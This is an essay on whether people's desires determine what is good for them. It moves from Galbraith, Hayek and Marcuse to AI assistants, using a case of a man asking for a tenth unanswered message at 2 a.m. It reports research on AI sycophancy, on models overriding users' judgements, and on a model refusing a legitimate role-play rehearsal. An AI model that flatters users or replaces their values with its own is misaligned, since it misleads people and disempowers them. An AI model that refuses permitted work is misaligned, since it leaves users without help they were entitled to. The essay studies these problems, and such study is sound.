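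The man's sister could object to his evenings of gambling on what Fromm would call authoritarian or humanistic grounds. Her ethics is authoritarian if she objects because their church forbids gambling, and she expects him to obey without asking why. If she objects because he is bored and used to love playing the trumpet, it is humanistic. Both objections imply that his desire to gamble does not settle what is good for him, so a view can deny this without being authoritarian.

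However, "human beings set the standards" could mean either that each person sets the standards for his own life or that humanity sets them through the science of human nature. Fromm's comparison with medicine suggests the second, in which case the man may have to listen to an expert. Fromm would say that this need not be sinister, because he distinguishes authority that rests on competence and welcomes criticism from authority that rests on power and fear. The distinction is a good one, but psychologists disagree about what it is for a person to flourish, whereas engineers agree about whether a bridge has collapsed. The man therefore has more reason to argue with an expert on living than with an engineer.

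### Wants that other people create

Critics who think people's desires settle what is good for them usually assume that those desires are people's own. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith questioned this assumption in *The Affluent Society* (1958). Economists commonly defend higher production by saying that it satisfies more wants, but Galbraith replied that this defence fails if production also creates those wants. It may do so passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, or actively, through advertising. Galbraith called this dependence of wants on production the dependence effect. A later edition of the book puts total advertising spending in 1987 at about 110 billion dollars.

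Galbraith imagines a man whom demons attack every morning, making him long for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. The man has every reason to find these things, however odd they are. But if he bred the demons himself, and each purchase makes them attack harder, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith concludes that we can no longer assume people are better off when an economy produces more.

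Galbraith's conclusion depends on how we count new desires. Suppose an advertisement gives a woman a desire of strength 5 for a coat, and she buys the coat. On a theory that counts every desire, she gains 5 points of well-being. Galbraith thinks she gains nothing, like a squirrel running on a wheel, because buying the coat only returns her to where she was before she saw the advertisement. His way of counting fits the case of Parfit's addict, whose daily injections seem to do her no good.

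The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that dismissing a desire because it is not innate means dismissing "the whole cultural achievement of man". He says that, apart from our desires for food, shelter and sex, we would have few desires if other people did not show us what to want. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, Hayek got his own taste for Jane Austen from others, and schools deliberately try to teach children to enjoy literature. If desires were unimportant because society created them, he argues, literature, music and painting would be nearly worthless.

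This complaint is one possible basis for the charge of anti-humanism, and it is a strong one. It refutes the view that a desire must come from within to be worth satisfying. But it leaves open whether some acquired desires are worth satisfying and others are not. Hayek's argument even seems to rely on such a difference. He uses literature as his example and calls the arts the "highest products of human endeavor", and his argument would have been less persuasive if he had used an everyday product such as chamber pots.

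Galbraith can also reply that he was writing about how urgent wants are. A hungry man does not need an advertisement to make him want food, and Galbraith infers that the wants advertisers can create are not very urgent. A novel may be well worth reading and still be less urgent than bread. This reply defends part of his argument but not the comparison with the squirrel, because a child who learns to love novels is not just back where she started.

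Hayek also denies that producers can determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but so do its competitors, and consumers also pay attention to their friends. He grants that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what its customers will want.

Hayek says that people are often persuaded to spend unwisely, so he does not claim that they always benefit from what they buy. He describes Europeans who went without enough food to dress respectably, and is willing to call this misguided. He objects to judging how much a desire matters by where it came from, and to the use Galbraith wants to make of that inference. Galbraith favoured more public services, and Hayek saw his argument as an attempt to justify coercing people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of.

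### True and false needs

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse (1964) makes a more radical criticism of wants that society creates in *One-Dimensional Man*. He defines false needs as those that particular social interests impose on people to repress them, and that perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He thinks that most of our needs to relax, have fun and buy what is advertised are false, and that only the vital needs, for food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

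Shieber (2024), in *Heteronomy, Repression, and Collective Wisdom*, argues that this definition is ambiguous because it mentions both where needs come from and what they do. A need might be false because it comes from outside the person or because it serves to repress people, and Shieber thinks we should prefer the second reading. Hayek's example of novels also suggests the second reading, since a love of Austen comes from outside but does not obviously repress anyone.

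On the second reading, a false need may still benefit the person who satisfies it. Suppose a factory worker loves his new car and works long hours of overtime to pay for it. Marcuse might say that the car keeps him in a stupefying job and makes him too comfortable to join a campaign for a shorter working week. If so, the car has bad consequences for him and his colleagues, and a desire theorist could agree. But Marcuse also calls such satisfaction "euphoria in unhappiness", which suggests that the worker is not doing well even while he enjoys the car. This suggestion is much closer to the value claim and harder to defend.

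William Leiss, another critic of consumer society, complained that calling people's needs false shows an "ill-concealed snobbery" about mass culture. Rachlis (1978), who reports the complaint in *Marcuse and the Problem of Happiness*, replies that Marcuse is criticising an illusion rather than a taste. People in rich societies suppose that existing arrangements are rational and as good as present resources allow. If the worker wants overtime only because he believes that nobody could run a factory on shorter hours, his desire rests on a factual mistake, which one could correct by showing him a factory that does. But if he just likes driving, there is no illusion to correct, and Leiss's complaint stands.

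Marcuse says that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are true, "but only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. He thinks their answer is not really theirs while others indoctrinate and manipulate them, but that no tribunal can justly decide for them either. So in 1964 he claimed that some desires do not benefit people, and he evidently thought he could see what most people could not. But he explicitly rejected a right to impose true needs on anyone.

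The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had "acquired the right to say of others what their true needs are", and how Marcuse had escaped the indoctrination that affects everyone else (1970, quoted in Fitzgerald's *Human Needs and Politics*, 1985). Marcuse could answer that people can notice one influence without escaping them all. An ex-smoker, for example, may see through cigarette advertisements while still falling for those about cars. But Marcuse would then need evidence about particular needs, like the evidence we have about smoking, and could no longer declare most people's wants false all at once.

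Marcuse would also have to say what could prove him wrong. A critic in Partisan Review (1976) suspects that he would count people as free only when their wishes agreed with his analysis. On that view, if a worker has read *One-Dimensional Man* and still wants the car, this only shows how thoroughly society has manipulated him. Mill faces the same problem when he explains away judges who prefer the lower pleasure.

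By the late 1960s, Marcuse's critics thought he had given up his scruples about power. In an October 1969 review in The New York Review of Books, MacIntyre says that Marcuse's essay on tolerance entitles an enlightened minority to suppress harmful opinions and re-educate the majority. Goldmann (1971) thinks that Marcuse opposed the very idea of an elite, but that his sharp division between what people now think and what reason requires forced him to consider a "dictatorship of the wise". Fitzgerald goes further and argues that any politics based on a theory of human needs has dangerous authoritarian implications.

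MacIntyre replies that people are rational only if they say what would count as evidence against their beliefs and expose those beliefs to criticism. A minority that silences its opponents therefore loses its means of finding out that it is mistaken. He also thinks that the plan would defeat itself, because "one cannot liberate people from above". Re-educating people makes them passive, which was Marcuse's original complaint. This resembles Badhwar's argument against forcing good values on people.

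Little of this is an objection to the value claim. MacIntyre describes most people in industrial societies as often confused and unhappy, but also often hopeful, critical and able to see real chances of happiness, and he accuses Marcuse of false contempt for them. Someone can share MacIntyre's higher opinion of ordinary people and still think that some of what they want does them no good. A theory of needs is also not enough to support Fitzgerald's inference, since Marcuse had such a theory in 1964 and still denied that anyone had a right to impose it.

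### A dictatorship over needs

MacIntyre compared Marcuse's programme to Stalinism. Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus, dissident Marxist philosophers of the Budapest School, lived under Hungary's communist government before going into exile in the late 1970s. Their *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983) sets out what *Totalitaryzm w swietle teorii krytycznej* (2016) calls the final version of the school's critical theory of totalitarianism. Krizan and Kiesche (1985), in *Dictadura sobre las Necesidades. La Escuela de Budapest*, treat the school's work as a critique of Eastern European social systems. In those systems, the ruling apparatus decided what to produce and so which needs people could satisfy, and people could not vote it out.

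Suppose a planning office decides that a town needs boots rather than dancing shoes. The office may be right that boots will do the townspeople more good. But a woman who loves dancing cannot buy the shoes elsewhere or replace the planners, and if she complains, they can tell her that she doesn't understand her true needs. The planners could have the same power without any theory of well-being, for example if they wanted the leather for the army, but a theory of true needs gives them an excuse for not listening to her.

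So "dictatorship over needs" is above all a complaint about power. Heller's view of the distinction between true and false needs is more complicated. In *The Theory of Need in Marx* (1976), she criticised manipulated needs and defended what she called radical needs, such as those for community and creative activity, which capitalism produces but cannot satisfy. Beilharz (2015), in *Agnes Heller*, connects this early theory to the later idea of a dictatorship over needs. According to the blog Progress in Political Economy, Heller held even in the early theory that society shapes all needs, including the most natural, and that it is a mystification to speak of true needs as if they had some pure content underneath. In a later essay, *Can "True" and "False" Needs Be Posited?*, she rejected the distinction itself. To sort other people's needs into true and false, a theorist would have to stand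 outside the society that formed her own needs, which nobody can do.

Heller's argument is strong against a theorist who claims to judge from no particular standpoint, but weaker against someone who cites a blood test or a man's own weekly reports that he is bored. The philosopher Nancy Fraser agrees that culture shapes people's needs and how they describe them, but denies that this makes every interpretation of those needs equally good. She would judge an interpretation by how people arrived at it, including whether everyone concerned could speak on fair terms, and by whom it leaves worse off. She does not think we can find the best interpretation by comparing it with the need as it really is.

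By that standard, a town meeting where the dancer can speak would judge the town's needs better than the planning office would. If the meeting votes for boots, that may be a fair way to use the leather, but dancing shoes might still have been good for her.

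## When may an AI assistant question what its user wants?

A company that trains an AI assistant decides how it will respond to the desires of millions of people, some of which may not benefit them. Suppose a man's partner has left him. He has sent her nine messages this week, and she hasn't answered any of them. At two in the morning, he asks his assistant to write a tenth. The company can train the assistant to write the message, comment on it or decline. It can't avoid this choice, because always writing what users ask for is also a policy.

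### Training on approval

A language model begins by learning to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have usually shown people pairs of responses and asked which they prefer. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices, and then reward the assistant for responses that the preference model rates highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers now also often generate training examples from documents about how an assistant should behave. OpenAI calls its document a model specification, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. But human feedback still plays a central part in training.

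People usually approve or disapprove of an assistant's answer within minutes. This does little harm when a woman wants a computer program, since she can run it and see whether it works. When she wants advice about her marriage, she judges the answer long before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that in such cases training rewards whatever pleases at the time. The result is usually called sycophancy, which they define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. They add that companies have business reasons to look no further than approval, since many charge by use and try to keep customers coming back.

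Measuring benefit by approval is cruder than any of the main theories of well-being. Even Lukas, who counts every desire, adds them up over a whole life, so the man's wish to write at two in the morning is weighed against everything he will want next week. A thumbs-up given at that moment records only that wish. People with different theories of well-being can therefore agree that users may approve of something that does them no good, though they may disagree about how often.

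### Messages that people wished they had not sent

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models sorted and summarised the conversations. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values.

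Severe risks were rare. The most common, that Claude would seriously distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming that colleagues were conspiring against them, arose in about 1 conversation in 1,300. Lesser risks were common on some subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. About 1 conversation in 5,500 showed signs that the user had already acted against their own values. Some users had sent Claude's drafts to former partners, relatives or people they were dating, and had immediately regretted it. According to one summary, they later said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

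The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average, as did those in which users had actually come to believe something false. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, probably because regret was often one of the signs of this. So approval was most misleading when people had not noticed anything wrong, since someone who wrongly believes that his colleagues are conspiring against him can be grateful for the supposed discovery.

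These ratings are rough evidence. Each covers a whole conversation, only some users give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to someone else. But if users had disliked these conversations, the ratings would probably have shown it. Using a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless responses did not solve the problem either. With Claude's help, the researchers wrote 360 artificial requests designed to elicit replies that, for example, make a moral judgement for the user. Picking the responses that the preference model rated highest did not much change how common such replies were.

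The study judges people's choices by their own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences. By that standard, someone who regrets sending a message made a mistake, and no outsider needs to make that judgement. An assistant that corrects people too readily can also fail this standard. In some conversations, Claude called users' partners "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them. Sharma and colleagues say that an AI that replaces the user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering that person, however good its intentions. So if the assistant tells the man that he deserves better and should forget her, it may wrong him in the same way as if it had talked him into writing.

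### Wanting more and liking less

Records of conversations cannot show what would have happened if the assistant had behaved differently. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial that measured liking, wanting and benefit separately. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly each version sought a relationship with the user by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it. Adding it made the model warm, so that it joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

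The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Differences in points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What the researchers measured | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging users found the model | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 points higher by the twentieth |
| How helpful they found it | No detectable difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher on average, and the gap grew |
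| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher after the month |
| Mood just after a conversation | 2.5 points better on average, but the gain shrank |
| Depression, anxiety and general well-being | No detectable difference |
| Loneliness and social connection | No detectable difference |

Over the month, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more but like it less, while about 45 per cent came to want it more and like it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would want it more and like it less. If the people using the warm version also discussed personal matters instead of politics, the estimate rises to one more person for every 11. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version rather than the warmest one, and the researchers calculate that typical models released in 2025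 were near that level of warmth.

Whether the warm conversations benefited people depends on the theory of well-being. If every desire counts, people benefited from each conversation they wanted to have. Heathwood would count only desires that involved genuine attraction, and people still felt some, since even in the twentieth session they found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones. A hedonist would count the better mood. The trial shows that a month of warm conversations left people no less depressed, anxious or lonely than a month of cold ones, but not that the warm ones did them no good at all. It also cannot settle whether talking to an AI is better than not doing so. The researchers compared these participants with 1,506 others who had only one conversation, but did not assign people to the two groups at random.

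Flattery may also affect people's lives outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while others were given no AI. By the end, those with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent just as much time with others. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to these participants feeling nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives.

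A fifth of a point is a small effect with more than one interpretation. The affirming AI may have made ordinary friends, who interrupt and have problems of their own, seem worse by comparison, or it may have shown some people how seldom anyone listened to them. In either case, many people like being affirmed. In a further experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels and chose one to continue with, and 54.6 per cent chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred to be challenged more often said that their choice gave the most objective advice.

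People also act on an AI's advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for twenty minutes and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. Anderson and colleagues add that their well-being did not improve as a result. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattering advice made people less inclined to act for the good of others.

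### What users notice and what they ask for

Many users can tell when an assistant is flattering them, which weakens one argument for the claim that someone else knows better what is good for them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, from the largest of the ChatGPT forums that they considered. Some users had tested the assistant by proposing a business idea they knew to be bad. Others pretended to be somebody else, compared the answer with a rival product's, or asked the same question in two ways to see whether the answer changed to suit them. Many then told the assistant to stop flattering them, for instance by asking it to play a stern critic.

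These users cared enough about flattery to discuss it on a forum, so they are probably better than most at noticing it. They also disagreed about whether it was bad. Some found it merely irritating, while others worried that it encouraged harmful decisions or dependence. People who were isolated, traumatised or mentally unwell often sought affirmation because it comforted them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. Other users thought that the same lonely people were most at risk of becoming dependent on it. Both may be right, since something that comforts a person can also make it harder for her to turn to friends later.

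Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked them how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was by far the most common request, made by 49 per cent. About 18 per cent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users, while only about 1 per cent wanted it to have influence. Obedience was requested by 5 per cent. Nobody asked for help with self-respect or finding meaning in life, which an AI designed to promote flourishing might try to provide. This is weak evidence that people don't want such help, because they wrote only about 40 words each and probably put down whatever came to mind first. The categories were also hard to apply, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately.

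The dispute over GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, shows how hard it is to interpret what users want. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI launched GPT-5, many users publicly asked the company to bring GPT-4o back, citing its tone and personality, some under the hashtag #keep4o. These users may simply have missed being flattered. OpenAI had already withdrawn some updates for being too flattering, and Anderson and colleagues observe that users complained when the assistant was too affirming, then when it became cold.

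But the protesters may have lost something of value. Kumar and colleagues took 50 requests for advice on self-discipline from Reddit and asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to judge four replies to each without knowing where the replies came from. GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. Both models did better than the most popular human reply, especially on long-term benefit. The judges were predicting that benefit, since nobody followed up with the people who had asked for advice. Still, their ratings make it hard to say that GPT-4o did no good to anyone who wanted it back.

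### Aiming at flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI developers should aim not only to prevent harm but also to build systems that actively support human flourishing. It compares present work on AI safety to a psychology that studies only mental illness. The paper defines flourishing broadly, as covering health, satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships, and says it may differ between cultures and individuals.

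Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this could become paternalistic. An assistant might contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push users towards a few favoured values and present this as kindness. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act in line with their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals. The man at the slot machines would be consenting to guidance if he put his name on the arcade's list. Laukkonen and colleagues also think that people who want a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

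In a more specific proposal, Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being, which users could choose to turn on. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the matter through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it. The provider would judge success by later results, such as whether users regretted what they did or made progress towards their goals.

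This proposal avoids most of what critics of paternalism object to, because users choose the mode, but the comparisons that support it are less careful. Anderson and colleagues point out that a good parent does not give a child sweets whenever the child asks, and that a good therapist does not accept everything a client says. The parent is an unfortunate example, because critics of paternalism object to treating adults like children. The therapist is a better one, because the client has come to her to be questioned.

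Measuring regret also has a weakness, because an assistant that gradually changed what people cared about could reduce their regret without benefiting them. If the man talked to it every night until he no longer cared about having friends, he would not regret losing them. His contentment would not be enough to establish how well off he was, as with the preferences of people who have adapted to hardship. Measuring progress towards his goals has the same weakness if the assistant has influenced those goals. The provider would need further evidence, such as whether he had wanted these changes before they happened.

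### Leaving the decision to the user

Some respondents to the survey that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied argued for deference. They wanted an AI to "leave the decision to the human" so that they could "make their own decision". Many of those with mixed feelings about guardrails, the rules that make a model refuse or add warnings, asked to be able to override them after a warning. Others rejected guardrails outright as censorship or said they left answers "watered down". One respondent wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the model refused to play the parent. The respondent called guardrails "concern-trolling", which means hindering people while pretending to worry about them.

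The respondent had a sensible reason for making the request that was refused, and practising on a machine might have made the real conversation easier. The request looked distressing, so a cautious company might think that refusing it protects people. But a model that considers only the words of a request can easily miss the reason behind it. The respondent knew why the rehearsal mattered, and by deferring, the model would have made use of that knowledge.

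Respondents also worried about whose values an AI would promote. They suspected designers, companies, governments and religious bodies of bias, and accused the models of being too Western, too left-wing or too right-wing. Although some of these accusations conflict, people who expect an assistant to have the wrong values have a reason to want it not to express them, even if they agree that some of their own desires do them no good. This objection is about who should decide, so it doesn't challenge the claim that some desires do not benefit people.

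Deference does not justify flattery, though people sometimes defend the two together. An assistant that calls the man's tenth message beautiful and urges him to send it is influencing him as much as one that urges him to go to bed. Someone who wants to make his own decisions has reason to object to both. He may also want to hear the truth, as almost half the respondents did, and it may be that someone who has left nine messages unanswered probably does not want to reply. So in the strongest version of deference, the assistant would be honest about the facts and let the user decide what to do.

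### A message at two in the morning

The woman who receives the messages matters too. Ten in a week could frighten her, and an assistant could decline for her sake without claiming anything about what is good for the man. To consider only his good, suppose that she does not mind the messages and has nothing to say in reply.

His reason for writing also matters. He probably wants to send the message mainly to get her back. If so, an assistant can doubt that it will work without doubting any of his aims, and most desire theorists would not count sending it as a benefit in itself. The value claim is in dispute only if he also wants to tell her how he feels for its own sake, whether or not she replies.

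The assistant could respond in five ways, which rely to different degrees on the claims about value, knowledge, advice and interference.

| Response | What the assistant writes | Claims it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The message | None |
| Comply and comment | The message, and a remark that the last nine had no reply | Advice |
| Ask | A question about what he hopes will happen when she reads it | Advice, in a weak form |
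| Suggest an alternative | An offer to keep the draft until morning | Advice, and usually some of the knowledge claim |
| Refuse | An explanation that writing to her again would not be good for him | Value or overall harm, knowledge and interference |

An assistant that helps a man with a message because he asked takes no view on whether the message will benefit him. The company that trained it may well believe that the message will do nothing for him and still think the decision is his, just as a sister might doubt that slot machines do her brother any good and still let him play. But if the assistant adds that the message is lovely and the recipient is bound to be moved, it is giving advice he did not ask for. Such praise needs justification as much as doubt does, though people complain about it less.

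An assistant that complies with a request but comments on it may still be claiming to know better than the user, depending on the comment. The assistant claims no superior knowledge by reminding the man that his nine messages got no reply, because he already knows that. If it says he will regret sending this one in the morning, it is claiming to predict his feelings better than he can. That may be true, since people are often poor at predicting their own feelings, but the assistant would need evidence about him or about people very like him. Even a modest remark can become offensive if he hears it every night, because by the fifth time he learns nothing from it except what the assistant's makers think of his judgement.

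Of the ways an assistant can raise the matter, asking requires the least confidence. Suppose the man answers that he said something cruel about her mother, that none of the nine messages apologised for it, and that he will stop after this one. The tenth message then looks reasonable, and the assistant can help him write a good apology. If he answers that he doesn't know what he hopes for, he may decide for himself to wait. But the question has to be a real one. If the assistant won't write anything until he gives an answer it accepts, it is in effect refusing to help him and taking longer to do it.

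If a user asks for help with a message at two in the morning, an assistant that offers to keep the draft until eight is deferring to his later judgement rather than its own. It is still assuming that he will judge better at eight, which is likely but not certain, because some people are braver at night and say things they have needed to say for months. If he can still have the message immediately, the offer gives him an extra option. Otherwise, the assistant is withholding help until he is in a state of mind that its makers prefer.

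To refuse for the man's own good, the company must believe much more: that the message would do him no good or would harm him overall, that it can tell this from a few lines of text, and that it may withhold help for that reason. He can still write to her himself, so he loses only the help. As with the £50 loan for the machines, such a refusal is probably not paternalistic on Gerald Dworkin's definition, but it is on Quong's if the company distrusts the man's self-control. The refusal would be a heavier burden for someone who finds writing difficult and relies on the assistant for every letter.

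Refusal is much easier to justify if the man asked for it. Suppose he told the assistant on Sunday not to help him write to her after midnight. An assistant that declines at two o'clock is then following his instructions, and the company need not judge what is good for him. The case is harder if he tells the assistant at two o'clock to forget what he said on Sunday. Anderson and colleagues would let him overrule it, but a restriction he can lift with one tap gives him little protection during the hours he set it for. He could instead decide on Sunday that a request to lift the restriction takes effect only in the morning, which would be stricter but still his own choice.

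In an emergency, such as the man writing that he will kill himself unless she replies, Sharma and colleagues would put his immediate safety before his empowerment. A soft paternalist could agree, since he may not be choosing voluntarily. Otherwise, the best response seems to be to write the message and make one honest remark to him, or to ask one question and then do as he says. Both give him the truth and the final decision, which many users ask for. The experiments offer some support for not simply affirming him but little for refusing, because none tested whether people are better off when an assistant declines to help.

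### One policy for millions

If the man phoned a friend at two in the morning, she might reasonably be blunter than the assistant, because she knows that he wrote to his last girlfriend in the same way and was ashamed of it for a year. The assistant may have only what he has typed to go on, and it will respond in much the same way to everyone who types something similar.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand men make this request in one night, and 700 would regret sending the message while 300 would be glad they had. If the assistant refuses them all, it may save some of the 700 from a mistake, though others will write the message themselves, and it fails the 300 who were right. If it writes the message with a brief remark, it will stop fewer of the 700, but the 300 lose only a few seconds. A friend can be firm with one man and help another, but a company that cannot tell the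 men apart has a reason to prefer the milder response, even if it is right about most of them.

Companies could try to learn more about each user. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built a system that tracks what people do on their computers and infers why they do it. It might infer, for example, that a student who has an AI do her homework also wants to learn the subject but has taken on too much. The researchers tested an assistant that used these inferences with 12 people, whose computer use the system observed for at least four days. Ratings of 35 tasks suggest that this assistant addressed people's underlying needs better than one without the inferences, and was just as useful for the immediate task.

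This makes the knowledge claim a little more credible for machines, but 12 people is a very small sample. On a scale from −3 to 3, the inferences also scored much higher than an earlier system's for depth (1.17 compared with −0.37) but no higher for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). A deep mistake about someone's motives can be worse than a shallow one. If the system infers that the man writes at night because he fears being alone, when he actually works late shifts, it will give him intimate advice that is wrong. To make such inferences, it also has to watch him all week, which he might put up with from a friend but not from a company.

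An AI assistant's mistakes can also affect far more people than one person's mistakes. A sister with too low an opinion of slot machines can mislead her brother, but other people get advice from their own relatives. If one company's assistant is prejudiced, like the patient participants who imposed their own patience on strangers, millions of users encounter the same prejudice. Even rare problems affect many people. At 100 million conversations a day, a number that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, their rate for actions against people's own values would mean about 18,000 cases daily. So companies cannot ignore a problem because it is rare, and they should be equally careful about a remedy that would fail only a few users in every thousand.

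A company also has interests that a good friend does not. If it earns more when people talk to its assistant for longer, it has a reason to let the man keep drafting until dawn and to call this respect for his choices. Kirk and colleagues mention that the deaths of young users have led to lawsuits and to reforms of the safeguards on these products. A company that fears being sued has a reason to refuse anything that might look bad in court, and to claim that it refused for the man's own good. Such a refusal would not strictly be paternalistic, since its purpose would be to protect the company.

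The man cannot easily tell which of these motives shaped the response he gets. A brief explanation would help only if it were true, and a company can train an assistant to sound caring whatever the company's motives. He would have better grounds for trust if the company published its policy, let outside researchers ask users some weeks later whether they were glad of the response, and kept to the policy even when it made people use the assistant less.
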